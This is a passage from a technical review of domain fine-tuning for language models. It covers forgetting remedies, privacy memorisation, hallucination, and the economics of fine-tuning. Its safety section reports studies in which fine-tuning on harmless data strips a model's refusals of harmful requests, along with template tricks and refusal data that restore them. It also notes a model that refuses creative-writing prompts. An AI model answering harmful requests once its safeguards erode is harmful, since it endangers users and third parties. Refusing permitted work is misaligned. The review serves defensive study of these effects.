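Both models learned as many facts with FINCH as with ordinary SFT, and their IFEval scores did not fall. No other method in the table achieved both results. LoRA gave the Qwen model almost no protection. Across two models and three kinds of task, the losses on four general benchmarks totaled 61.9 points with SFT and 3.9 with FINCH.

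The theory supports the method less strongly than these scores do. It gives only an upper limit on forgetting, and the proof covers a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments. Prashant and colleagues also tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and taught the new facts through tidy questions and answers about 200 authors rather than through long documents. But the method changes only the learning rate, so a developer who already runs the training can try it with little extra effort.

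### Rewriting the training answers

FINCH takes smaller steps when the loss is high. Another way to limit the damage is to lower the loss by making the training text more probable under the model. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with on-policy distillation.

RAFT first has the original model rewrite each reference answer in its own words. A program discards rewrites whose meaning differs too much from the reference answer. Another model then merges each remaining rewrite with its reference answer, and several judge models pick the best result.

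Training on these merged answers combines an ordinary SFT loss with a distillation loss on the student's own outputs. The original model is the teacher, and it is given the merged answer before it scores the student. Without that answer, the teacher would lack the domain information and would pull the student back towards its old answers. RAFT also adjusts the weight of the distillation loss throughout training so that neither loss dominates.

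Li and colleagues tested RAFT on three small chat models and five subject areas, with about 2,000 questions and answers in each. The table shows percentages averaged over the five areas.

| Model | Domain accuracy: original | SFT | RAFT | IFEval: original | SFT | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 10.6 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 31.2 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 51.2 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
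| Phi-4-mini | 11.6 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 53.9 |

Li and colleagues report that RAFT improves IFEval scores over SFT by an average of 10.2 per cent in relative terms. Most of this gain comes from SmolLM3, the only model that SFT had damaged much. The other two had lost only about 1 and 2 points, so they offer little evidence about whether RAFT preserves instruction-following. All three models had the same training data and the same low learning rate, so the variation between them again shows how much the loss of instruction-following depends on the model.

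In a separate test on SmolLM3, merged answers alone raised IFEval scores by 3 to 4 points in two subject areas and not at all in a third. Adding the distillation raised scores by another 2 to 6 points, so it contributed more than the merged answers.

The domain scores are all low, and some of the tests are small. The business scores differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, which suggests a test of only around 80 questions.

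In this study, plain on-policy distillation did not repeat its earlier success. SmolLM3's IFEval score was 2 points higher than with SFT, Llama's was 1.6 points lower and Phi's was the same. The choice of prompts may explain why the earlier result was better. Thinking Machines distilled on a broad set of general requests in a separate stage, whereas RAFT's distillation uses the domain questions, and the plain version apparently did too. If so, distilling on general instructions would be a better way for a company to restore general instruction-following.

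### Keeping both models

Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, keep both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so a single set of weights doesn't have to hold both old and new abilities. Their method, critical-point routing, selects one of the two models at every token.

The decision comes from a small network called a router. To train it, Ki and colleagues ran both models over the domain training data and compared their most likely next tokens with the correct ones. A critical point is a token that the original model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. The router learns to recognise such points from the original model's internal state.

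When the system writes an answer, the next token has the probability

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{tuned}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on a running average of the router's outputs, which weights the current token's output and the previous average equally. If the average is below 0.35, $\lambda$ is 0 and the original model writes the token alone. If it is above 0.65, the fine-tuned model writes the token alone. In between, $\lambda$ equals the average. For example, if the average starts at 0 and the router outputs 0.9 for two tokens in a row, the average rises to 0.45 and then to 0.675. The system therefore blends the two models for the first token and uses only the fine-tuned model for the second.

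The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three domain benchmarks and three general ones.

| Model and domain | Domain: original | Tuned | Routing | General: original | Tuned | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 38.3 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 40.8 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 54.3 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 64.4 |
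| Gemma 3 4B, medicine | 40.1 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 61.9 |

Routing between the original and fine-tuned models beat the fine-tuned model alone on the subject it was tuned for in all four cases, and general ability stayed within a point of the original model's or exceeded it. In the mathematics examples, the fine-tuned model mostly generated numbers and operators, while the original generated the words between them.

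The general benchmarks here are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure whether routing preserves instruction-following. Routing might still preserve it, since the original model generates about two-thirds of the tokens. But following an instruction such as "Answer in one sentence" can depend on a single token, the one that ends the answer, and the router learns which model should generate that token from domain data alone.

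Running two models also takes more memory, and answers took 1.4 times as long as with the fine-tuned model alone. But the method works on someone else's fine-tuned model. Ki and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B with a public mathematics model that scored 85.4 per cent on mathematics but only 45.2 on the general tests. Routing raised the general score to 64.1, slightly above the original model's, but lowered the mathematics score to 73.0.

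## What does domain fine-tuning do to safety, privacy and factual accuracy?

Domain fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, repeat private details from its training records, and give wrong answers about facts it used to get right, even when the training data is accurate and harmless. The measured damage ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals, and some remedies work by limiting what the model learns.

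### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in their training. A company's own data rarely contains refusals, so fine-tuning on it trains the model almost exclusively to answer.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly refusals can disappear by fine-tuning two chat models on harmless examples from the Alpaca collection and counting how often the models answered harmful requests. The table gives these rates as percentages.

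| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The full fine-tuning was unusually destructive. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had dropped from 69 to 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A careful developer would reject such a model before testing its safety. The LoRA rows are closer to normal practice. In those, Llama kept most of its knowledge but stopped refusing many of the requests it had refused before.

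Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. After fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose higher. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 97 per cent of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token.

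The ease of repair is better evidence that the model kept some of what it had learned about harm. Ten refusal examples brought harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 refusal examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. So few examples could hardly have taught the model what is harmful from scratch.

### When a format mismatch protects

The prompt template also affects how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first showed this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on school mathematics under five templates and tested each version under all five. One template included a safety prompt, which is a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. The table shows some of the results. Harmful answers are shown as the percentage of 400 harmful requests for which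 a GPT-4 judge gave the model's answer the worst rating.

| Template in training | Template in use | Mathematics score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | Chat with safety prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Chat with safety prompt | Chat with safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Plain chat | Chat with safety prompt | 30.0 | 1.1 |
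| Alpaca wording in chat markers | The same | 33.1 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca wording in chat markers | Plain chat | 15.6 | 8.1 |
| Plain chat | Alpaca wording in chat markers | 24.7 | 20.5 |

Including the safety prompt in both training and use led to more harmful answers than leaving it out of both. Omitting it in training and adding it in use worked best, an approach Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

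This conflicts with the usual advice to keep the format identical. The frozen-prompt argument may explain why it works. If the safety prompt precedes thousands of mathematics answers and never a refusal, the model can learn to treat it as part of the mathematics task. A safety prompt that never appeared in training would keep more of its original effect. Lyu and colleagues did not test this explanation and say their understanding of the method remains limited.

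The mismatch lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points, though the model still scored well above the original. Other mismatches lowered scores far more. The model trained on Alpaca wording scored below the original when used with plain chat. A version trained on Alpaca wording without chat markers scored 6.1 under a minimal text template, where the original scored 15.3. The last row shows that mismatches don't always protect safety either. The grid supports only the narrow advice to keep the markup and task wording the same and add only the safety prompt.

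The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the safety prompt was present in both training and use, 27 per cent of answers were harmful, compared with 4.5 per cent when it was present only in use. The mathematics scores were similar, at 73.1 and 72.4 respectively. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers only 0.75 per cent of the time with the safety prompt, so fine-tuning still made it less safe.

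Adding about 2,500 refusals to the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers to similar requests, but it worked less well on harmful requests written to resemble the mathematics problems. When the safety prompt was used both during and after training, the added refusals cut harmful answers to these mathematics-like requests from 38 to 12 per cent. When the prompt was used only after training, the rate was 5 per cent without the added refusals and 4 per cent with them. As with Martin and Roger's classifiers, a company should therefore test on requests that resemble its own training data.

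### Templates in distillation

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when a small student model learns from a larger teacher's token probabilities. They trained three students on harmless instructions, formatted either in the model's own chat template or as plain text without its special tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in one benchmark that each student answered.

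| Student | Used in chat format: original | Trained in chat format | Trained on plain text | Used with plain text: original | Trained in chat format | Trained on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

Student models trained on plain text remained nearly as safe as before training when prompted in chat format. Budathoki and colleagues therefore suggest training without the chat template and deploying with it.

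The right half of the table shows the limit of this advice. The students trained on plain text became much less safe when prompted with plain text, so training had damaged their refusals in a format chat users don't normally see. The protection depends on controlling the prompt format, which anyone with the weights can change.

The protection also reduced how much the students learned. Gemma's ROUGE-L score (out of 100) was 22.4 before distillation, 23.6 after training on plain text and 30.2 after training in chat format. Mixing the two formats equally didn't avoid the trade-off, as Gemma's score rose to 29.6 but it answered 39 per cent of the harmful requests.

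Budathoki and colleagues removed parts of the chat template at test time to find out which one caused the loss of safety. Without the tokens that mark the boundaries of the text and its turns, all three chat-trained students still answered more harmful requests than the originals did. Removing the role labels gave mixed results, partly because it also made the original models less safe. No single component explained the loss across all three model families.

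The paper attributes the loss mainly to the student's template, but its own test gives this little support. When the teacher used plain text, Gemma answered 19.2 per cent of harmful requests after training on plain text and 18.3 per cent after training in chat format. The large loss appeared only when both student and teacher used the chat template. Students whose template differed from their teacher's may simply have learned less.

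### Safety after training on real domains

Safety losses from training on domain data have often been smaller. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA to train small chat models on healthcare, law and finance. After training, the two models that normally refused harmful requests answered 3.3 percentage points more of them on average. The largest increase was for Gemma 2 2B on healthcare, from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent. Paramkusham trained in an Alpaca-style template but tested safety in the chat template, so the mismatch may have hidden part of the damage, as it did for Budathoki's students.

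Efforts to preserve safety in this study failed. Mixing in answers from a public collection of human preferences added another 9.6 percentage points, on average, to the share of harmful requests answered. Most of the mixed-in answers were helpful replies, not refusals. Guo and colleagues' repair probably needed so few examples because they were explicit refusals.

An earlier version of the study reported that Llama 3.2 1B answered 70 per cent of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is 10 per cent. The scoring program had missed many refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the program checked for a straight one.

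Larger medical models show mixed safety results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, scored Qwen3-8B at 5.60 and a medically fine-tuned version at 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one medical model was safer than its general-purpose counterpart, but several were less safe.

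Medical fine-tuning can also harm clinical judgement. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety-related measure. When given contradictory information, the fine-tuned model failed 12 cases that a stronger model got right, compared with 8 for the base model. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

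A single safety test may also be unreliable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied a surprising amount after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A company should repeat the test across several training runs and read a sample of the answers.

### Private records in the weights

Suppose a hospital's training data includes a patient's name, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The name then adds 6.9 to the loss. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict the name, so the model can reduce this loss only by learning the name itself.

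*TRAP* (2026) describes memorisation as a model's fit to what its training records do not share. In its experiments, memorisation grew with higher learning rates, smaller training sets and training past the point where the loss on unseen data was lowest. Rare groups within an otherwise uniform dataset were also more exposed. When training stopped at the point of lowest loss, model size had no consistent effect. Stopping there is an easy precaution, though it doesn't remove all memorisation.

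In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. The task was to write follow-up plans, for which patients' names were irrelevant. They gave each model the text that had preceded a name and checked whether it produced that name or any other name from the records. The table shows the number of matches.

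| Model | Correct name: before training | After | Any name from the records: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 3,272 | 9,185 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 945 | 4,803 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 1,234 | 499 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 1,781 | 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 1,183 | 1,437 |

The models in the "before" columns had presumably never seen the reports and were guessing plausible German names. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning didn't consistently make a model more likely to give the correct name. Several models did produce more names from the records after fine-tuning, although Llama 3.1 8B mostly repeated a smaller set of them. These counts are close to a lower limit, since Szep and colleagues found that more elaborate methods extracted more.

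Repeating a sensitive item in the training data raises the risk that a model will reveal it, but no particular count is safe, and studies disagree about how much repetition matters. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once an item appears often enough, though the number of repetitions needed varies between models and training runs. In Szep and colleagues' data, how often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher.

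Deduplication, which removes repeated text, is still worthwhile. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it directly reduces successful extraction, though *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) calls it only a partial remedy. Ordinary deduplication targets long repeated passages, so it would miss an email address that recurs in a thousand different messages. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts the method by deleting the headers that contain repeated addresses and keeping the rest of each message.

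Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee. During training, it limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, then for any set of outcomes $S$ the training procedure $M$ satisfies

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Szep and colleagues used values from 2 to 8, with $\delta$ at 0.00001. If an attacker could guess a patient's name correctly 0.01 per cent of the time from a model trained without that patient's record, training on the record could raise this to at most about 0.07 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 2, and 30 per cent when it is 8. Actual leakage may be far below these limits, but readers need the value of $\varepsilon$ to judge how much protection "differentially private" training guarantees.

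The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If twenty reports name the same patient, a model trained without one of them can still learn the name from the other nineteen, which is another reason to deduplicate. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* argues more broadly that such a guarantee doesn't by itself show that nobody can extract a text.

On the discharge reports, differential privacy cut the number of names the models reproduced from the records by over 60 per cent, more than any other method Szep and colleagues tried. But training was unstable and often needed larger batches and more time, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text. The method has also worked in pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that no memorised text was detected in the output of a Gemma model pretrained with differential privacy, while every ordinary Gemma model compared with it produced some.

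Szep and colleagues found it easier to treat the model after fine-tuning, using either DPO, which trained it to prefer masked text to text with names, or "unlearning", which lowers the probability of chosen details. These methods gave more consistent results and protected better when an attacker sampled many answers. But *Memorization Is Not Extraction* warns that light fine-tuning on loosely related public text can bring back supposedly unlearned material. A company that updates its model regularly would have to test for leaks after every update.

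Access limits reduce the number of people who can try to extract data, but they leave the data in the weights, as do filters that block exact copies. *PrivacyXray* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible detector that uses a model's internal states to classify private details in an answer as real or invented. It was right 93 per cent of the time on average, mainly on synthetic records. At that rate, it could support other protections but not replace them.

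With retrieval, software can check whether a user may see a document before adding it to the prompt. A fine-tuned model can't reliably withhold training data from particular users, because all users query the same weights. If only some employees may see a set of records, it is safest to keep those records out of the training data.

### New facts and wrong answers

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported that training a model on facts it didn't know made it more likely to give false answers about facts it did know. According to *PRISM* (2026), the harm appeared as the model eventually learned the unfamiliar examples.

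Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They sorted simple questions, such as what a country's capital is, by whether a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters always or never answered them correctly. They trained the model on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had known before the training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

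| Training | New facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Known and new facts | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| The same, changing only the attention weights | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| The same, with self-distillation | About 93 or more | About 91 |

Accuracy on the other known facts reached 93 per cent in the first pass or two, then fell by 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Stopping early would avoid this drop, but mainly because the model wouldn't yet have learned the new facts. Training only the attention weights has the same drawback, so it suits a company that wants to teach a format or tone but not the facts in its examples.

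Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while protecting old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then added a penalty for moving the student's token probabilities away from the teacher's. LoRA and penalties on weight changes protected old facts much less.

To find the cause, they taught the model which countries invented places belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but training on a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. A general shortage of storage would have caused similar damage in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

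Their explanation treats the network as a memory that stores each fact under a "key", the model's internal representation of its subject. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" as the location of Milan changes by roughly

$$\Delta = \eta \, a \, (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ depends on the answer, and the product in brackets measures how similar the two keys are. A random code has a key less like Milan's, so it disturbs Milan less. Names with intermediate similarity caused intermediate damage, as this predicts. By the same reasoning, a company whose new products have names much like its old ones should check that the model still describes the old ones correctly.

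The effect was smaller on ordinary instructions. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting point. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting point, and the quality of the answers improved slightly.

Forgetting doesn't explain why a model invents answers about things it never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on answers that go beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. They split the answers into separate claims, asked the base model several questions about each one, and counted a claim as known if the model recalled it consistently. They then trained Qwen3 4B on answers with different shares of known claims, keeping the numbers of answers and refusals constant. The table shows how the models did when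 asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training only on known claims made the model more accurate when it answered, but it refused much more often and gave fewer correct facts in total. When half the training claims were known, the results were hardly better than when none were, which suggests that a moderate share of unfamiliar claims is enough to teach the model to guess. A full version of the method also refused 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

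This remedy deletes a company's private facts from the training data, so it can't teach them to the model. It suits companies that fine-tune for behaviour and supply facts through retrieval. A company that wants new facts in the weights could try self-distillation, or the method in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which takes less compute and adds a small number of facts the model already knows late in training.

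The net effect on real domain data depends on the model. Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Gemma 2 2B lost 6 to 7 points after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after training on law or finance.

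## How should one choose between restoring the format, rewriting the prompt and fine-tuning?

The best repair to try first is the quickest one that could work. Restoring the training format may take an afternoon, and rewriting a prompt a few days. Fine-tuning usually takes weeks, and a company has to repeat it when the base model is retired. A team can find out which repair to try by running the same questions in four versions. Fine-tuning is worthwhile mainly when a task is stable and heavily used, and prompting and retrieval have already proved inadequate.

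### Compare the tokens

To check whether the format has changed, one can run the messages from one training example through both the code that prepared the training data and the live software, then find the first place where the token IDs before the answer differ. Comparing the text instead can miss a difference, because a special token looks the same on screen as its characters typed out. Typical differences are a doubled start-of-text marker, a missing line break or an automatically added default system prompt, and each takes minutes to fix.

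Users of hosted models usually can't see the tokens, but they can compare the messages their software sends and the model version it calls. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) recommends logging every input in full and keeping the wording, templates, retrieval code, sampling settings and model name together under version control. Dingler argues for this practice without testing it, but cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions. If the two token lists match, the next step is to check whether the model has changed.

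Sometimes a company can't go back to the old format because a new platform imposes its own template or the company changed the instructions on purpose. It then needs to know how much worse the model performs with the new format.

### Four tests on the same questions

To choose, one can test the model on about 200 real questions with checked answers, none from the training data. The test should run each question in the old format and the new one, both with and without the facts needed to answer it. A person should pick out the facts so that search errors don't affect the result. The test should use the same sampling settings and length limits throughout, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. With three answers per question in each of the four conditions, it takes 2,400 calls, or $24 at one cent each.

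The table shows four patterns, with invented scores in per cent.

| Likely cause | Old format | Old format, facts added | New format | New format, facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format mismatch | 80 | 82 | 55 | 57 |
| Missing knowledge | 50 | 80 | 49 | 79 |
| Missing skill or a faulty test | 30 | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Knowledge that only the old format brings out | 78 | 82 | 50 | 80 |

In the last row, adding the facts closes the gap between formats. The model can work in the new format but recalls less of what it learned in training, so either restoring the format or supplying the facts would help.

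A fine-tuned model may score lower in a new prompt format because the format doesn't match the one used in fine-tuning, or because the new prompt is worse. The company can tell these apart by testing the original model, from before its fine-tuning, in both formats. If the fine-tuned model loses 17 points in the new format and the original loses 5, roughly 12 points come from the mismatch. If both lose 17, the company should rewrite the prompt.

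Testing the original model also helps when adding facts to the prompt doesn't improve the fine-tuned model's score. Goyal and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of supplied documents. In that case, the facts will raise the original model's score but not the fine-tuned model's. If every score is low, an expert can answer twenty of the questions using the same facts. If the scoring program marks the expert wrong too, the test is faulty.

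### A worked case

All the figures in this case are invented. An insurer fine-tuned a small chat model to answer staff questions about its policies, then moved it to a platform with a different chat template. The original model does equally well in both formats. The fine-tuned model gets these results on 200 questions:

| | Without the policy text | With the policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Old format | 124 correct (62%) | 162 correct (81%) |
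| New format | 90 correct (45%) | 126 correct (63%) |

The new format lowers the score by 17 points without the policy text and by 18 with it. Adding the text raises the score by 19 points in the old format and by 18 in the new one. The insurer therefore has two separate problems, a format mismatch and missing policy knowledge.

Chance could produce some of these gaps. Since both formats use the same questions, only those that change from right to wrong, or the reverse, affect the difference. Suppose that, without the policy text, the model answers $b = 46$ questions correctly only in the old format and $c = 12$ only in the new one. For $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

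$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{58 - \frac{34^2}{200}} = 0.036$$

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points, either side of the 17-point loss, so the loss is real but could be anywhere from 10 to 24 points. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, the margin would double to 14 points, and the insurer could hardly tell a small problem from a large one. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and twenty questions about one policy provide less information than twenty about different policies.

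Restoring the old format should bring the score from 45 back to about 62 per cent. Adding retrieval could then raise it to at most 81 per cent, the score in a test where a person chose the passages. If the search program finds the right passage for 85 per cent of questions and wrong passages don't lower the score, the insurer can expect $0.85 \times 81 + 0.15 \times 62$, or about 78 per cent.

The model got the remaining 38 questions wrong even with the right text and the right format. Only these suggest a missing skill, and someone should read them before fine-tuning. If most of them need the same calculation, such as a refund for part of a year, adding a worked example to the prompt or giving the model a calculator may be enough.

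### Why not fine-tune on the new format?

The insurer could instead train the model again on examples in the new format, which would probably raise its score in that format. But if every new example uses the same prompt, the model may come to depend on the new format as it did on the old one, and the problem would return at the next change of platform. This is an inference, but a result from Li and colleagues supports it. Their robot model still depended on its original wording after more training on that wording.

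A second round of training may also weaken general instruction-following and refusals, when editing a template file might have fixed the problem. Retraining becomes reasonable if the new format has to stay and rewriting the prompt doesn't restore performance. The training data should then vary the prompt and include some instructions that change the correct answer.

### When fine-tuning is justified

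OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends writing tests first, then improving the prompt, and fine-tuning only for some uses. This order also suits other companies' models. Among the advantages of fine-tuning, it lists training on more examples than a prompt can hold, using shorter prompts and getting good results from a smaller model. It also suggests training on sensitive data to avoid putting it in every request, but this needs care because the model may memorise the data.

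Before fine-tuning, a company should expect the task to stay the same long enough to justify the work, and it should have enough checked examples. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If those 50 make no difference, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. These numbers come from experience with OpenAI's own models, but a trial with 50 examples is cheap on any model.

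Good training examples can be hard to get. In *You probably don't want to fine-tune*, Couch (2026) points out that companies often lack consent to train on real customer data, and that model-written data is less varied than real data. Many models asked for a story write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne, and a thousand model-written insurance claims could be just as repetitive. Couch also distrusts any test on which a small fine-tuned model beats the best general models. This distrust is too sweeping for narrow classification tasks, although the small safety classifiers described earlier did lose their lead on other data.

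Finally, before a company fine-tunes, prompting and retrieval should have failed on current models, not just on last year's. In Couch's trials of a simple coding task in late 2025, no model with fewer than 35 billion parameters succeeded in any of ten attempts. By September 2026, a model with 8 billion succeeded eight times in ten. A company that spent those months fine-tuning a small model might have got the same result by waiting.

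### The break-even point

Fine-tuning to save money pays off after $N$ calls, where

$$N = \frac{T + U}{c_{\text{prompt}} - c_{\text{tuned}}}$$

$T$ is the cost of preparing data, training and testing, $U$ is the cost of upkeep over the period, and the denominator is the saving per call. If the fine-tuned model isn't cheaper per call, fine-tuning never breaks even.

The training run is often a trivial part of $T$. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B on Thinking Machines' service, so three passes over 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1.32. Most of the money pays people to collect examples, read outputs and repeat the run with different settings.

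Suppose an assistant's prompt has 2,500 tokens of fixed instructions and 500 tokens that vary, and its answers have 300 tokens. At the prices Couch lists for Claude Sonnet 5 ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), each call costs $0.0090. Suppose also that a fine-tuned small model would cost $0.0007 per call, that preparing it costs $40,000 and that a year's upkeep costs $20,000. Then

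$$N = \frac{60{,}000}{0.0090 - 0.0007} \approx 7.2 \text{ million calls}$$

That is about 20,000 calls a day for a year. But providers often charge less for a repeated opening stored in a cache, and for Sonnet 5 the discount is 90 per cent. With the fixed instructions cached, each call costs $0.0045, and the break-even point rises to 15.8 million calls, or 43,000 a day. Companies that fine-tune only to shorten a prompt should therefore check the cache price first. Cache prices also change. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, storing text in the cache will cost 1.25 times the normal input price on its newest models from January 12, 2027.

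Hosting can add a large fixed cost. OpenAI charged by the token for fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2024, but a company that runs its own model usually rents a machine by the hour. Couch compares renting one H100 processor for about $44,000 a year with buying tokens from Sonnet 5. If 90 per cent of the tokens are cached input, 9 per cent are other input and 1 per cent are output, a million tokens cost

$$0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 10 = \$0.46$$

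The rent would buy about 96 billion tokens, so the rented machine must handle 182,000 tokens a minute, day and night, to break even. One H100 can easily manage that rate, but finding so much steady demand for a single task is difficult, and the company also pays for idle hours. The break-even rate depends heavily on caching. If no input were cached, a million tokens would cost $2.08 and the rate would fall to about 40,000 a minute. Neither rate accounts for the cost of training or upkeep.

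### Upkeep when base models retire

A fine-tuned model can be used only as long as somebody runs its base model. If the provider in the cached example retires the base model after six months, the company has to recover the $40,000 and half a year's upkeep in that time, which takes 72,000 calls a day instead of 43,000.

A Google customer wrote in a 2026 forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, that they had fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in production. Google planned to shut that model down in June, and no Gemini 3 model could yet be fine-tuned. Prompts also need retesting on a new model, but their owner can start as soon as the model is available.

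OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models shut down, on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the model for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* set an earlier date, October 23, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 Nano and o4-mini.

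OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the closure, but *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better. The company added that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The comparisons of prompting and training in earlier sections make this plausible for many tasks. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what surrounds a model, so the article's broader claim that the work has moved to that area deserves some caution.

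Other providers have continued to offer fine-tuning, and some have expanded it:

- Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026.
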